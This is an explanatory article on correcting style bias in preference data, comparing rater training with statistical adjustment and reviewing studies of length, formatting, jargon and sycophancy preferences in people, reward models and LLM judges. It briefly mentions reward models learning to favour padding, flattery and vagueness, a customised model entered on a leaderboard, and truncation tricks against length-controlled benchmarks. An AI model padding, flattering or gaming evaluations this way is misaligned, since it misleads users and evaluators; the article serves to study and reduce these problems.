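# Correcting style bias in human preference data: training the raters or adjusting the data

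## How style enters preference votes, and the two places to correct it

Developers of AI chatbots use human opinion both to rank their models and to train them. They usually show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The rater's choice is called a preference vote. Raters tend to favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted and more confident, including some that are wrong. Developers can try to correct this bias by training raters to judge differently or by adjusting the data after the votes are collected.

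Suppose a home baker asks whether a recipe for a 9-by-13-inch cake pan will fit a 9-inch round one. One answer says in one sentence that it won't, because the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. The other confidently explains, over four paragraphs with headings, bold type and a bulleted list, that the pans are the same size. A rater who doesn't work out the areas can only go by how the answers read, and the long one reads better. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and so has a stake in criticising free public votes, reports a real vote about these two pans in which the wrong answer won. A rater could catch this error with a minute of arithmetic, but may have no way to check an answer about a drug interaction.

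*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested how length and factual errors affect people's choices between answers. GPT-4 wrote answers to 40 general questions at about 50 or about 100 words, some with deliberate errors, and people's choices were converted into Elo ratings, chess-style scores that start at 1000. Among crowdworkers, long answers with several major factual errors scored 1025, while short correct answers scored 970. The errors were obvious; one sample answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. A panel of 20 better-educated raters reversed the order, with 892 for the long wrong answers and 1029 for the short correct ones, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The crowdworkers' preference was modest, since a 55-point gap means the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time.

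### From one vote to a score

On *Chatbot Arena*, a public website now called Arena, a user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous language models, votes for one, and only then learns which models wrote them. The operators turn the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

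If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, the odds are e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), and A should win 73% of the votes. In practice, the scores are unknown, so a computer looks for the ones that make the observed votes most probable. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Leaderboards usually stretch the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 100-point lead then means winning about 64% of the votes.

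The model simplifies people's preferences, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways those preferences can depart from it. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They can also want different things from one another, which a single score per answer can't show.

### From one vote to a trained model

Votes also shape the models themselves. The standard route appears in Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a project at OpenAI that taught language models to summarise posts from the forum Reddit. Labellers chose the better of two summaries. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and returns a number. For each vote its training loss was

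−log σ(reward of the preferred summary − reward of the other)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the same one as in the formula above. This is the Bradley-Terry model with one change: the score belongs to an individual answer, where on a leaderboard it belongs to a whole model. The loss is large whenever the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round. In the last step the researchers let a language model write summaries and used reinforcement learning to raise their reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. A later shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model on the votes directly.

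None of these steps checks why raters voted as they did. If long answers win votes, training rewards length, and the model learns to write longer answers. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the leaderboard's operators said afterwards that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

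### A notation for what the rater sees

A style feature is a property of how an answer is presented, such as its length, its formatting or the confidence it expresses. The raters' response to it fits into the Bradley-Terry model with one extra term:

perceived score = quality + (rater's bias × style feature)

The rater votes on the perceived score, but the developer wants to know the quality. The idea has a history outside AI. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a method for ranking people or items from pairwise comparisons. Each evaluator has one bias parameter that distorts the true score of everyone in a given group. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) applies this approach to chatbot answers, where the group might be all answers that contain Markdown, the markup used for headings, lists and bold type.

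For the two cake-pan answers, let the correct one have quality 1 and the wrong one quality 0, and let the style feature be 1 for the long formatted answer and 0 for the short one. A rater with no bias picks the correct answer 73% of the time, as in the example above. A rater with a bias of 1.5 perceives a score of 1 for the correct answer and 1.5 for the wrong one, and picks the correct answer only 38% of the time. If most raters lean the same way, collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Biases that differ from rater to rater partly cancel out in a large sample, but their average, the shared bias, remains. Ferrara and colleagues argue that preference training absorbs this shared bias and can amplify it. The formula also counts quality in full in every vote, as if raters could always see it, so it overstates their accuracy when they can't.

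### When an effect of style is not a bias

Long answers win more often, which is an effect of style. Style bias is the part of that effect that does not reflect a real difference in quality, and it can be much smaller than the whole effect. A longer answer may contain a step the reader was missing, and headings help readers find the paragraph they need. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, which the paper attributes to people preferring complete and detailed answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with ratings, although its survey of what people want from AI answers had not asked about length.

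In some data, the longer output is almost always the better one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at several intended levels of quality, and the longer output was better in 99.3% of the pairs. Human raters chose the better output 66.9% of the time. Removing everything that correlates with length from those votes would also remove nearly all the information about quality.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) ran into the same problem in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Code blocks were associated with winning when users asked for code and with losing when they asked for a piece of writing. Voters seem to have considered whether the format suited the task rather than favouring code blocks regardless, although the prompts were sorted by keyword and nobody has validated that sorting. Models that used more bold type, lists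 and headings also ranked higher overall. They may be better models that organise their answers well, or ordinary models that gain votes by looking organised. We can't tell which from the ranking, because it is based on the same votes.

Some features are also easier to measure than others. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* describes Arena's own correction, which covers the length of the answer and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. A short script can count all of these, and Zilinskas and colleagues added emoji, code blocks, readability formulas and variety of vocabulary. Confidence and fluency are harder to measure. The pan answer sounds certain because of what it leaves out, and a script can't search for a missing "probably". Yet such qualities matter to raters. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers gave correct answers with grammatical mistakes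 a rating of 1015, slightly below the 1025 for fluent answers with major factual errors. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human) has to assess confidence, and that judgment can be biased too. Lambert makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

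### Where each correction acts

Rater training is instruction, practice or feedback that people receive before or while they judge. It acts at the earliest point, on the rater's bias itself, and may also get raters to look harder at quality. Statistical adjustment is applied to existing votes or scores, at any of several later points.

| Stage | Product | Correction at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| A rater compares two answers | A preference vote | Rater training |
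| A regression combines many votes | Win rates and leaderboard scores | Adjustment: extra terms for style features beside the terms for the models |
| A reward model learns from the votes | A score for any answer | Adjustment: changes to the reward model's training or to the scores it gives |
| A language model learns from the rewards, or from the votes directly | A model with new habits | Adjustment: a length correction or a bias term in the training objective, as in BA-DPO |

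Adjusting the data can correct only for style features that somebody has measured. If the operators of a leaderboard subtract the advantage of bold type, a wrong answer that uses it still keeps whatever it gained by sounding sure. Instructions can warn raters about misplaced confidence without anyone having to measure it, though raters may not be able to follow them. Training also can't correct votes that people have already cast, and a public website can do little to train visitors who vote once and leave.

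### Both corrections in one project

Stiennon and colleagues used both in 2020. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers found fairly poor, so this time the team managed the labellers closely. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

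In the main task, labellers wrote down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the original post, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who knows the post would miss. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they differed. The team provided a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

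On a test subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the labellers matched the researchers' taste about as closely as could be expected. Because that taste was the standard throughout, the labellers would have learned any bias in it as good practice. The project had no comparison group of untrained labellers, so the 77% does not show how much the training contributed. Leaving out the votes of labellers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model, which is some evidence against large gains from selecting people.

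Even with this training, length affected the votes. The team had restricted the human-written reference summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) to limit the effect of length, but within that range longer summaries still won more votes, and the models learned to write them. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicted each vote from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the votes for summaries of equal length. The preference for their largest feedback-trained model over the human-written references dropped by about 5%, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only imitated human summaries.

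The reward model favoured longer summaries more than the people whose preferences it was trained on did. The researchers asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, the largest reward model preferred the improved version about as often as human raters did, 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, humans still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63 to 66% of the time (the paper's main text and appendix give slightly different figures).

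A side investigation in the same paper shows how a length correction can remove real differences in quality. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the highlights the news site published with it, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were also about 50% longer. When a regression adjusted their score to the length of the highlights, their lead shrank from 0.69 points to 0.14, which on its face looks like a strong bias towards length.

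The researchers then looked at individual judgments. About 0.5 points of the lead came from 20 comparisons out of 143 in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. Leaving out a key point shortens a text but is still a fault, and adding information that isn't in the article is a fault unrelated to length. The labellers had mostly been right, and the regression had attributed much of their good judgment to length.

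The researchers could find this out because they had the article. Their labellers also had the original post when they voted, and the instructions defined accuracy as agreement with it. The rater of the two cake-pan answers has no such text. Feedback that teaches raters to judge better has to come from someone who knows which answer should have won, and an adjustment that removes only the bias has to distinguish useful detail from padding. Both seem to require an answer key, meaning independent knowledge of which answers are correct. What can either correction achieve without one?

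## What votes can and cannot reveal when correctness is hidden

Without an answer key, developers can still tell from the votes which raters favour long answers more than others do, but not how biased the raters are as a group. A group that keeps choosing long answers may be biased towards length or may be right. Ferrara and colleagues prove both results for the rater model above, in which the perceived score is the quality plus the rater's bias times the style feature.

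### A constant that changes no vote

Take a style feature that is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Pick any number c, add it to the quality of every long answer, and subtract it from every rater's bias. The perceived score of a long answer becomes

(quality + c) + (bias − c) × 1 = quality + bias

which is what it was before. Short answers have a style feature of 0, so their scores don't change either. Every vote is exactly as probable as it was, and no number of votes can favour one value of c over another.

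Votes can, however, reveal how raters' biases differ. Suppose two raters judge the same pairs, each with one long and one short answer. For each rater, the log-odds of picking the long answer are the quality gap, which is the same for both raters, plus that rater's bias. Subtracting one rater's log-odds from the other's cancels the gap and leaves the difference between their biases. If two raters have no pairs in common, a third who shares pairs with both can link them, and the theorem requires that such links connect the whole pool. It gives no estimate for a rater who saw only answers of equal length, and the estimate for a rater who always chose the long answer diverges to infinity.

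Votes also reveal how answers of similar length compare in quality. When both answers are long, the bias adds the same amount to each and cancels out. A developer can therefore rank the long answers among themselves and the short ones among themselves, but can't tell how much better or worse the long answers are than the short ones. "Quality" here means whatever the raters respond to in common, apart from the style feature. If none of them can see whether an answer is correct, quality in this sense doesn't include correctness.

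The votes leave the raters' average bias undetermined, and that bias is what matters for training. A language model in training is given prompts and answers but not who cast which vote, so it can reproduce the average bias but not the differences between raters. In theory, leaving c in the reward multiplies the trained model's odds of writing the long version of an answer rather than the short one by e^(c/β), where β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the value Ferrara and colleagues use, a c of only 0.41 multiplies those odds by about 60.

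### From 69% to 60%

Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 69% of pairs. The log-odds are ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. A second group of raters, after some training, chooses the longer answer in 60% of the same pairs, which is 0.41. Both groups saw the same answers, so in this model the quality gap cancels and the training moved the bias by about 0.39. The remaining 0.41 could be quality, bias or a mixture, and some of the possibilities look like this:

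| Extra quality of the longer answers | Bias without training | Bias with training | What the training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.39 | Created a bias against length |
| 0.41 | 0.39 | 0 | Removed the bias exactly |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.41 | Removed about half of the bias |
| −0.50 | 1.30 | 0.91 | Removed less than a third of the bias |

Every row predicts that untrained raters prefer the longer answer 69% of the time and trained raters 60%. In the first row, the untrained raters were right and the training overcorrected. In the last row, the longer answers are actually worse, but both groups prefer them. A developer who treats the trained raters as unbiased is assuming the second row, and the votes don't support that choice over the others.

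Even the 0.39 depends on the model's assumption that all raters have the same view of quality and differ only in bias. Training people to check claims also changes their view of quality, in which case the 0.39 combines that change with the change in bias.

A test can make a method seem better at measuring bias than it is if the raters in the test have little bias in common. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports a test of the earlier ranking method on artificial raters whose biases were spread evenly between −5 and 5. The method estimated individual biases with a mean squared error below 0.3, compared with about 8.3 for guessing zero for every rater. This is good evidence that the method can tell raters apart. But biases spread this way average close to zero, so these raters had almost no shared bias for the method to detect.

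### The same problem with LLM judges

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't help. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) analyse a panel of LLM judges whose scores depend on two hidden quantities, the quality of an answer and a nuisance factor such as its length. Suppose one of two judges scores purely by quality and the other purely by length, and that across the sample quality and length are unrelated and have the same bell-shaped distribution. If the judges swapped criteria, the table of scores would look statistically the same. Their theorem covers this swap and every partial mixture of the two criteria. Even with unlimited scores, nobody can tell which pattern is quality without further information or assumptions.

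An earlier method, which both of them also worked on, appears to contradict this. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared influences "without access to ground-truth labels". It assumes that a few hidden factors lie behind the judges' scores, and it can separate those factors under certain conditions. One condition is that the judges fall into groups whose scores are independent of each other after accounting for the factors.

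The method still needs a rule for deciding which factor is quality. By default, it picks the factor behind the strongest variation that the judges share, assuming that other influences are usually weaker or affect only some judges. If every judge responds more to length than to errors, this rule will pick length. Where the assumption looks doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers with human ratings, or choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly.

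The assumption helps on some data and not on others. On votes from *Chatbot Arena*, Shin and Sala found that the better version of CARE agreed with the human choice 59.6% of the time, against 51.7% for a majority vote of the judges. On human votes from another benchmark, MT-Bench, the better version reached 59.4%, below the 61.3% for simply averaging the judges' scores. Both tests measured agreement with human votes, so a higher figure could mean that CARE identified quality or that it picked up a taste the judges and voters share.

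### When a regression leaves out correctness

Now split quality up and treat correctness separately. For a given pair, let

log-odds of choosing the first answer = a × (difference in correctness) + b × (difference in style)

where a is the weight raters give correctness and b is their style bias. Somebody without an answer key has to drop the first term and regress the votes on style alone. If style and correctness are related in the sample, the style coefficient absorbs part of the missing term. Let d be the slope of correctness on style, meaning how much the difference in correctness rises on average when the difference in style rises by one. Putting d × (difference in style) in place of the missing difference gives

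style coefficient ≈ b + a·d

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. The formula is a linear approximation. The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, so leaving out a variable also distorts the coefficient in smaller ways that the formula does not capture.

Subtracting the whole coefficient can overcorrect. Suppose a = 1.0, b = 0.3, and the longer answer is correct 40 percentage points more often than the shorter one, so d = 0.4. The coefficient is then 0.7, and subtracting all of it removes 0.3 of bias and 0.4 of the raters' good judgment. Before the subtraction, raters chose the longer of two correct answers 57% of the time. Afterwards, the shorter one wins 60% of the time, which is a slightly larger bias in the opposite direction.

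Suppose instead that the longer answer is correct 30 percentage points less often, so d = −0.3. The coefficient is then 0, so the regression shows no effect of length. The raters are just as biased as before, but their preference for length and their dislike of errors cancel out. At d = −0.5 the coefficient would be −0.2, and an adjustment would give long answers extra credit.

The approximation is close enough for these purposes. If only the longer answer is correct in 40% of pairs and the two are equally correct in the rest, the formula gives 0.7 and an exact calculation gives 0.66. A leaderboard regression also includes terms for the models, which account for differences in their average correctness, so d there reflects only the remaining association between style and correctness.

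The same formula offers another explanation for the fall from 69% to 60%. Suppose the bias is 0.80 both before and after training, and untrained raters give correctness no weight. Training gets them to check claims, which raises a from 0 to 1.0. Longer answers in this sample are wrong more often (d = −0.39), so the coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.41 and the votes become more accurate, even though the bias has not changed.

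The slope d also depends on the set of answers used to estimate it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that how much a reward model relies on a feature depends on both the model and the answers used to measure that reliance. A coefficient estimated from one set of answers can therefore be wrong for the answers a language model writes after further training.

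### Confounders, mediators and direct effects

A confounder is something that affects both the style of the answers and the votes, so the two move together without one causing the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of a website with both medical experts and lay users. Experts ask about niche topics, so they get complex answers full of jargon, which they also like. The votes will then favor jargon, although most lay users might hate it. The confounder is the voter's expertise. Correctness can also be a confounder, if a more careful model gives answers that are longer and more often correct.

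Assigning prompts to raters at random, instead of letting them judge answers to their own questions, breaks the link between who asks and who votes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also require enough variation in how features combine. If work-related questions always get a formal answer, no regression can separate the effects of topic and tone. The JudgmentBench data come close to this extreme, with almost no pairs in which the shorter output was better.

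Meeting both conditions still doesn't isolate the bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the observed votes then have a causal interpretation, so one can predict how people would vote on a different pair of answers. But this only predicts what people would choose, whether or not they would be right to choose it. If adding headings raises the log-odds of an answer being chosen by 0.80, that figure combines any bias toward headings with any real help they give readers.

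AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A model may win partly because it writes longer answers and the judge likes length. Length is then a mediator, a step on the way from a cause (the model) to its effect (the win). *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length this way and estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long, by setting the length term in a regression to zero. This approach is based on the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of a cause while the mediator stays at a fixed value.

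Whether a leaderboard should use that quantity depends on why the longer answers win. If one model's answer is longer because it includes a step that the other omits, comparing the two at equal length removes a deserved advantage. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as contributing to quality directly, by making answers more complete, while also passing on the effects of hedging and flattery. A single coefficient for length can't remove the effects of hedging and flattery while keeping the benefit of completeness.

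Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against deliberate abuse of this ambiguity. A developer could cut off a model's answers wherever the model does badly, so that its poor answers are also its short ones. The regression could then attribute the losses to shortness, and the length correction would cancel them. To prevent this, they added a weak penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute ambiguous losses to the model first. That choice is an assumption, because the split cannot be determined from the data alone.

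Style bias is the controlled direct effect of style on votes, meaning the effect style has when quality is held fixed. Estimating it by regression requires a measure of quality, which a developer without an answer key lacks. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the usual corrections remove a regression coefficient, which may not equal the controlled direct effect. Finding the direct effect requires experiments that change style, or strong independence assumptions that preference data don't justify.

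### What no adjustment can add

Even a developer who knew the shared bias exactly might not learn which answers are correct. Suppose raters compare a long and a short answer about a drug interaction and can't check either. They read the same words whichever answer is right, so 69% choose the long one in either case. An adjustment uses only the votes and measured style features, which don't depend on which answer is right, so its result doesn't either. If the bias is known to be 0.80 in log-odds, subtracting it turns the 69% into 50%, which correctly reflects that these votes contain no information about the drug.

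This argument is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory, which holds that no calculation on data can contain more information about an unknown fact than the data did. Adjusting votes can reveal the effect of correctness by removing influences that hide it, but only if correctness affected the votes.

Training can change the votes themselves. If raters learn to look up the interaction in a reference work, more of them choose the long answer when it is right and fewer when it is wrong. In the notation above, a rises from zero. At a = 1.0, raters pick the correct answer of two in the same style 73% of the time, up from 50% before training.

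But the result depends on what the training teaches. A session that only warns people about long answers lowers b and may leave a at zero. The votes then move from 69% towards 50% whichever answer is right, and the developer could have got the same result at less cost by subtracting with a formula. A warning can add information if raters who stop relying on length start to read the claims instead, but not if they lack the knowledge or sources to judge those claims.

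Many cases lie between full checking and none. Suppose a is 0.1, perhaps because one rater in ten or so knows the subject. If two answers have the same style, the correct one then wins 52.5% of votes. A single vote is almost no evidence of which answer is correct, but after about 1,600 votes this small lead reaches two standard errors. Hardly anyone collects that many votes on a single pair of answers, but a large leaderboard can pool that many for a pair of models. Adjusting for style there can expose a real difference in correctness that the bias was hiding.

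### Anchors and what they assume

To fix the shared bias, a developer has to bring in something from outside the votes, an anchor. Each one comes with an assumption.

| Anchor | How it fixes the shared bias | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | The regression can include correctness on these questions | Raters are equally biased on questions that nobody can check |
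| Expert labels | The experts' judgments define zero bias | The experts can tell what is correct and have no style bias of their own |
| Strongest agreement, as in CARE | The largest shared factor counts as quality | Judges respond more to quality than to any style feature |
| A chosen target rate | Somebody decides how often the trained model should show the feature | The feature has a fair or proper rate |
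| The starting model's rate | The trained model keeps the habits it began with | Those habits were acceptable |
| Style-only edits | Both versions make the same claims, so correctness can't explain the votes | The edit leaves the content intact, and presentation has no value of its own |

Developers can measure style bias most directly by mixing questions with known answers in with ordinary ones, but the result may not apply to the ordinary questions. A rater comparing two solutions to an equation can judge the math, while a rater comparing two opinions on a legal strategy may have little to judge except style. The bias measured on equations would then underestimate the bias on legal questions.

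A few expert labels can be enough, because votes already determine the differences in bias between connected raters. In principle, one rater known to have zero bias would determine the bias of everyone else. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased, but leave it to future work. Someone would first have to establish that those raters are unbiased, which is the original problem again when the questions have no known answer. In the example with 69% and 60%, declaring the trained raters unbiased would mean treating the 0.41 as quality by definition.

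Target rates suit some features much better than others. Ferrara and colleagues give the example of a model that signs its answers with a first name. A developer can reasonably require that half of the names be women's, and a model that uses women's names 46.5% of the time needs a shift of 0.14 in log-odds to reach half. No comparable rate exists for length or formatting. Ferrara and colleagues regard the starting model's rate as the only sensible reference point for these features, although they also describe that rate as an accident of its earlier training. Whether developers choose a target or keep the starting model's rate, they are deciding how the model should write and have not measured the raters' bias.

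Style-only edits measure how raters respond to style, even when nobody knows which answers are correct. The two versions make the same claims, so the slope d is zero by design and hidden correctness can't distort the coefficient. The coefficient combines the value of the presentation with the raters' bias towards it, and votes can't separate the two. Ferrara and colleagues give the example of two identical answers, one signed Emily Miller and the other Greg Miller. Few people would argue that either name makes an answer better, so the whole effect is bias. That is harder to say of headings, which can help the reader.

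The edits also have to change only style. A rewrite that removes padding may also remove a useful caveat, and votes against the shorter version would then partly reflect that loss. Shin and Sala show that errors of this kind do the most damage when the effect of style is weak. They generated their edits without any correct answers, although they used a validation set to choose among kinds of edit and to tune the method.

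## Experiments that change only the style of an answer

Experiments that change only the style of an answer don't need an answer key, because the edit doesn't affect whether the answer is right. For example, the wrong cake-pan answer could become one plain sentence that still claims the two pans are the same size.

Suppose raters see many such pairs, with the order of the versions randomised, and choose the formatted version 60% of the time. If the two versions in each pair make the same claims, formatting raises the log-odds that these raters choose an answer by 0.41.

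### Rewriting an answer twice

Language models usually write the second version, and they tend to change more than they were asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues showed in *RATE* (2024) how much this can distort a result. They planted typos in film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether reviews started with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel appeared to have lowered its reward by two points.

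The researchers' solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it starts with a vowel again, then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Neither rewrite has typos. For this review, both rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, which is correct. Across all the reviews, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers planted, while the estimate from a single rewrite got worse as they planted more.

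The method assumes that the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the reward model's response to them doesn't depend on the feature being tested. Correcting typos fits both assumptions, but changing length may not. The rewriting model tends to add information when it lengthens a text and drop some when it shortens one, so these changes don't cancel.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found that length had much less effect than it appeared to have in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They concluded that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between the answers.

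### Where people and reward models disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare how reward models and people judge five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to tone the feature down. The two rewrites made up the pair.

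Each of the five features had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from *Chatbot Arena*. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, for a total of 1,500 judgments, and the majority decided. Paid online raters judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these often required expertise, so they knew what the study was looking for.

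People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, but the four reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and on both jargon and vagueness they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Three LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. People and reward models agreed most closely on structure. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

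People disliked the longer versions, which is surprising because longer answers usually win ordinary votes. Jargon shows a similar reversal. In a sample of the reward models' training data, an answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without it. In ordinary answers, jargon and length may come with content that raters like, and the edit removes that advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a feature stands out more when everything else is equal. Padding that a model adds on request may also be worse than the length an answer needs.

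The individual human verdicts were noisy. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so three raters choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, although the option to choose a tie may have lowered these figures somewhat. Their preference against longer versions is still clear over the whole set. But a reward model's disagreement with the majority on a single length pair is very weak evidence that the model is wrong.

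### Training reward models on exaggerated answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took existing votes in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to exaggerate it. They then trained the reward models to prefer the original winner to the rewritten answer, using 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

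| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The models chose the exaggerated version less often for all five features. The average gap between their rate and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But judging by the intervals, disagreement clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. For structure and sycophancy, the models hadn't preferred the exaggerated version more than people did before training, so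 the training appears to have overcorrected.

The overcorrection follows from how the training examples were built. Each example pairs two different answers, one of which had already won, so the answers differ in more than style. These examples teach the model that the feature goes with losing, whether or not the model was biased towards it, and the number of examples affects how strongly it learns this. The researchers used the human verdicts on the style-only pairs to check the result, but a developer could use them earlier to decide which features need correcting and when to stop. GPT-4o wrote the edits for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to recognise how GPT-4o exaggerates.

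### Two people and thirty pairs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether LLM judges favor Markdown more than people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each answer twice with the same content, once in Markdown and once in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of these pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. Soumik discarded a third person's choices because that person had picked the first version every time. Five LLM judges compared the same pairs, and some judges called some pairs ties.

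| Who judged | Chose Markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. By this definition, four of the judges are biased. GPT-4o is not, because it chose Markdown about as often as the two people did, and Soumik suggests its preference may reflect a real gain in readability. Llama picked Markdown in 22 of the 23 pairs where it made a choice. It seems only moderately biased in Soumik's comparison because it called about a quarter of the pairs ties.

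The human figure is very uncertain. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points, so the two people's underlying preference for Markdown could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Gemini Pro's rate is 27 points above the top of that range, so the study shows that Gemini Pro chose differently from these two people. It can't show what readers in general prefer. One of the two chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Nor can the study establish that GPT-4o matches people, since a difference of ten points in either direction would also fit the data.

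A gap between judges and people can arise even if the judges are unbiased. Suppose Markdown makes every answer slightly easier to read. A perfectly consistent judge would detect this each time and correctly choose Markdown in all 30 pairs, while a person who barely notices the difference might choose it in 17. Soumik's breakdown by topic is consistent with this. Gemini Pro and Claude always preferred Markdown for math questions, but for creative writing Gemini Pro preferred it only slightly and Claude did not prefer it. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers, but also says that the human study confirms the preference is a bias.

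Better consistency can't explain the length result of Bharadwaj and colleagues, because their reward models chose the longer version more than half the time, while people chose it less than half the time.

Matching human preferences doesn't prove that a reward model is unbiased. If people like lists for no good reason, a model can match their preferences perfectly and have the same bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for structure in both people and models. This could be a shared bias, or the lists may have helped readers. To find out, an experimenter could give each version of an answer to different readers and test how quickly and accurately they can report what it claims. This would measure one benefit of formatting without anyone needing to know whether the claims are true.

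### When an edit changes the claims

Some edits change the content by accident. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair for length, the short version states that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, resistance training and lower cortisol. Any of these additions could be wrong, so a rater who prefers the short version may be reacting to them rather than to the length. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers without adding facts, but 16 of the results were shorter than the originals.

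Other edits inevitably change the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers vague by telling GPT-4o to mention more aspects of the topic without enough detail, and reversed this by telling it to go deeper into one aspect. The two versions therefore contain different information, so people who prefer the specific one are partly judging quality. A sycophantic edit can also change the content, because agreeing that modern art is lazy makes a claim about modern art.

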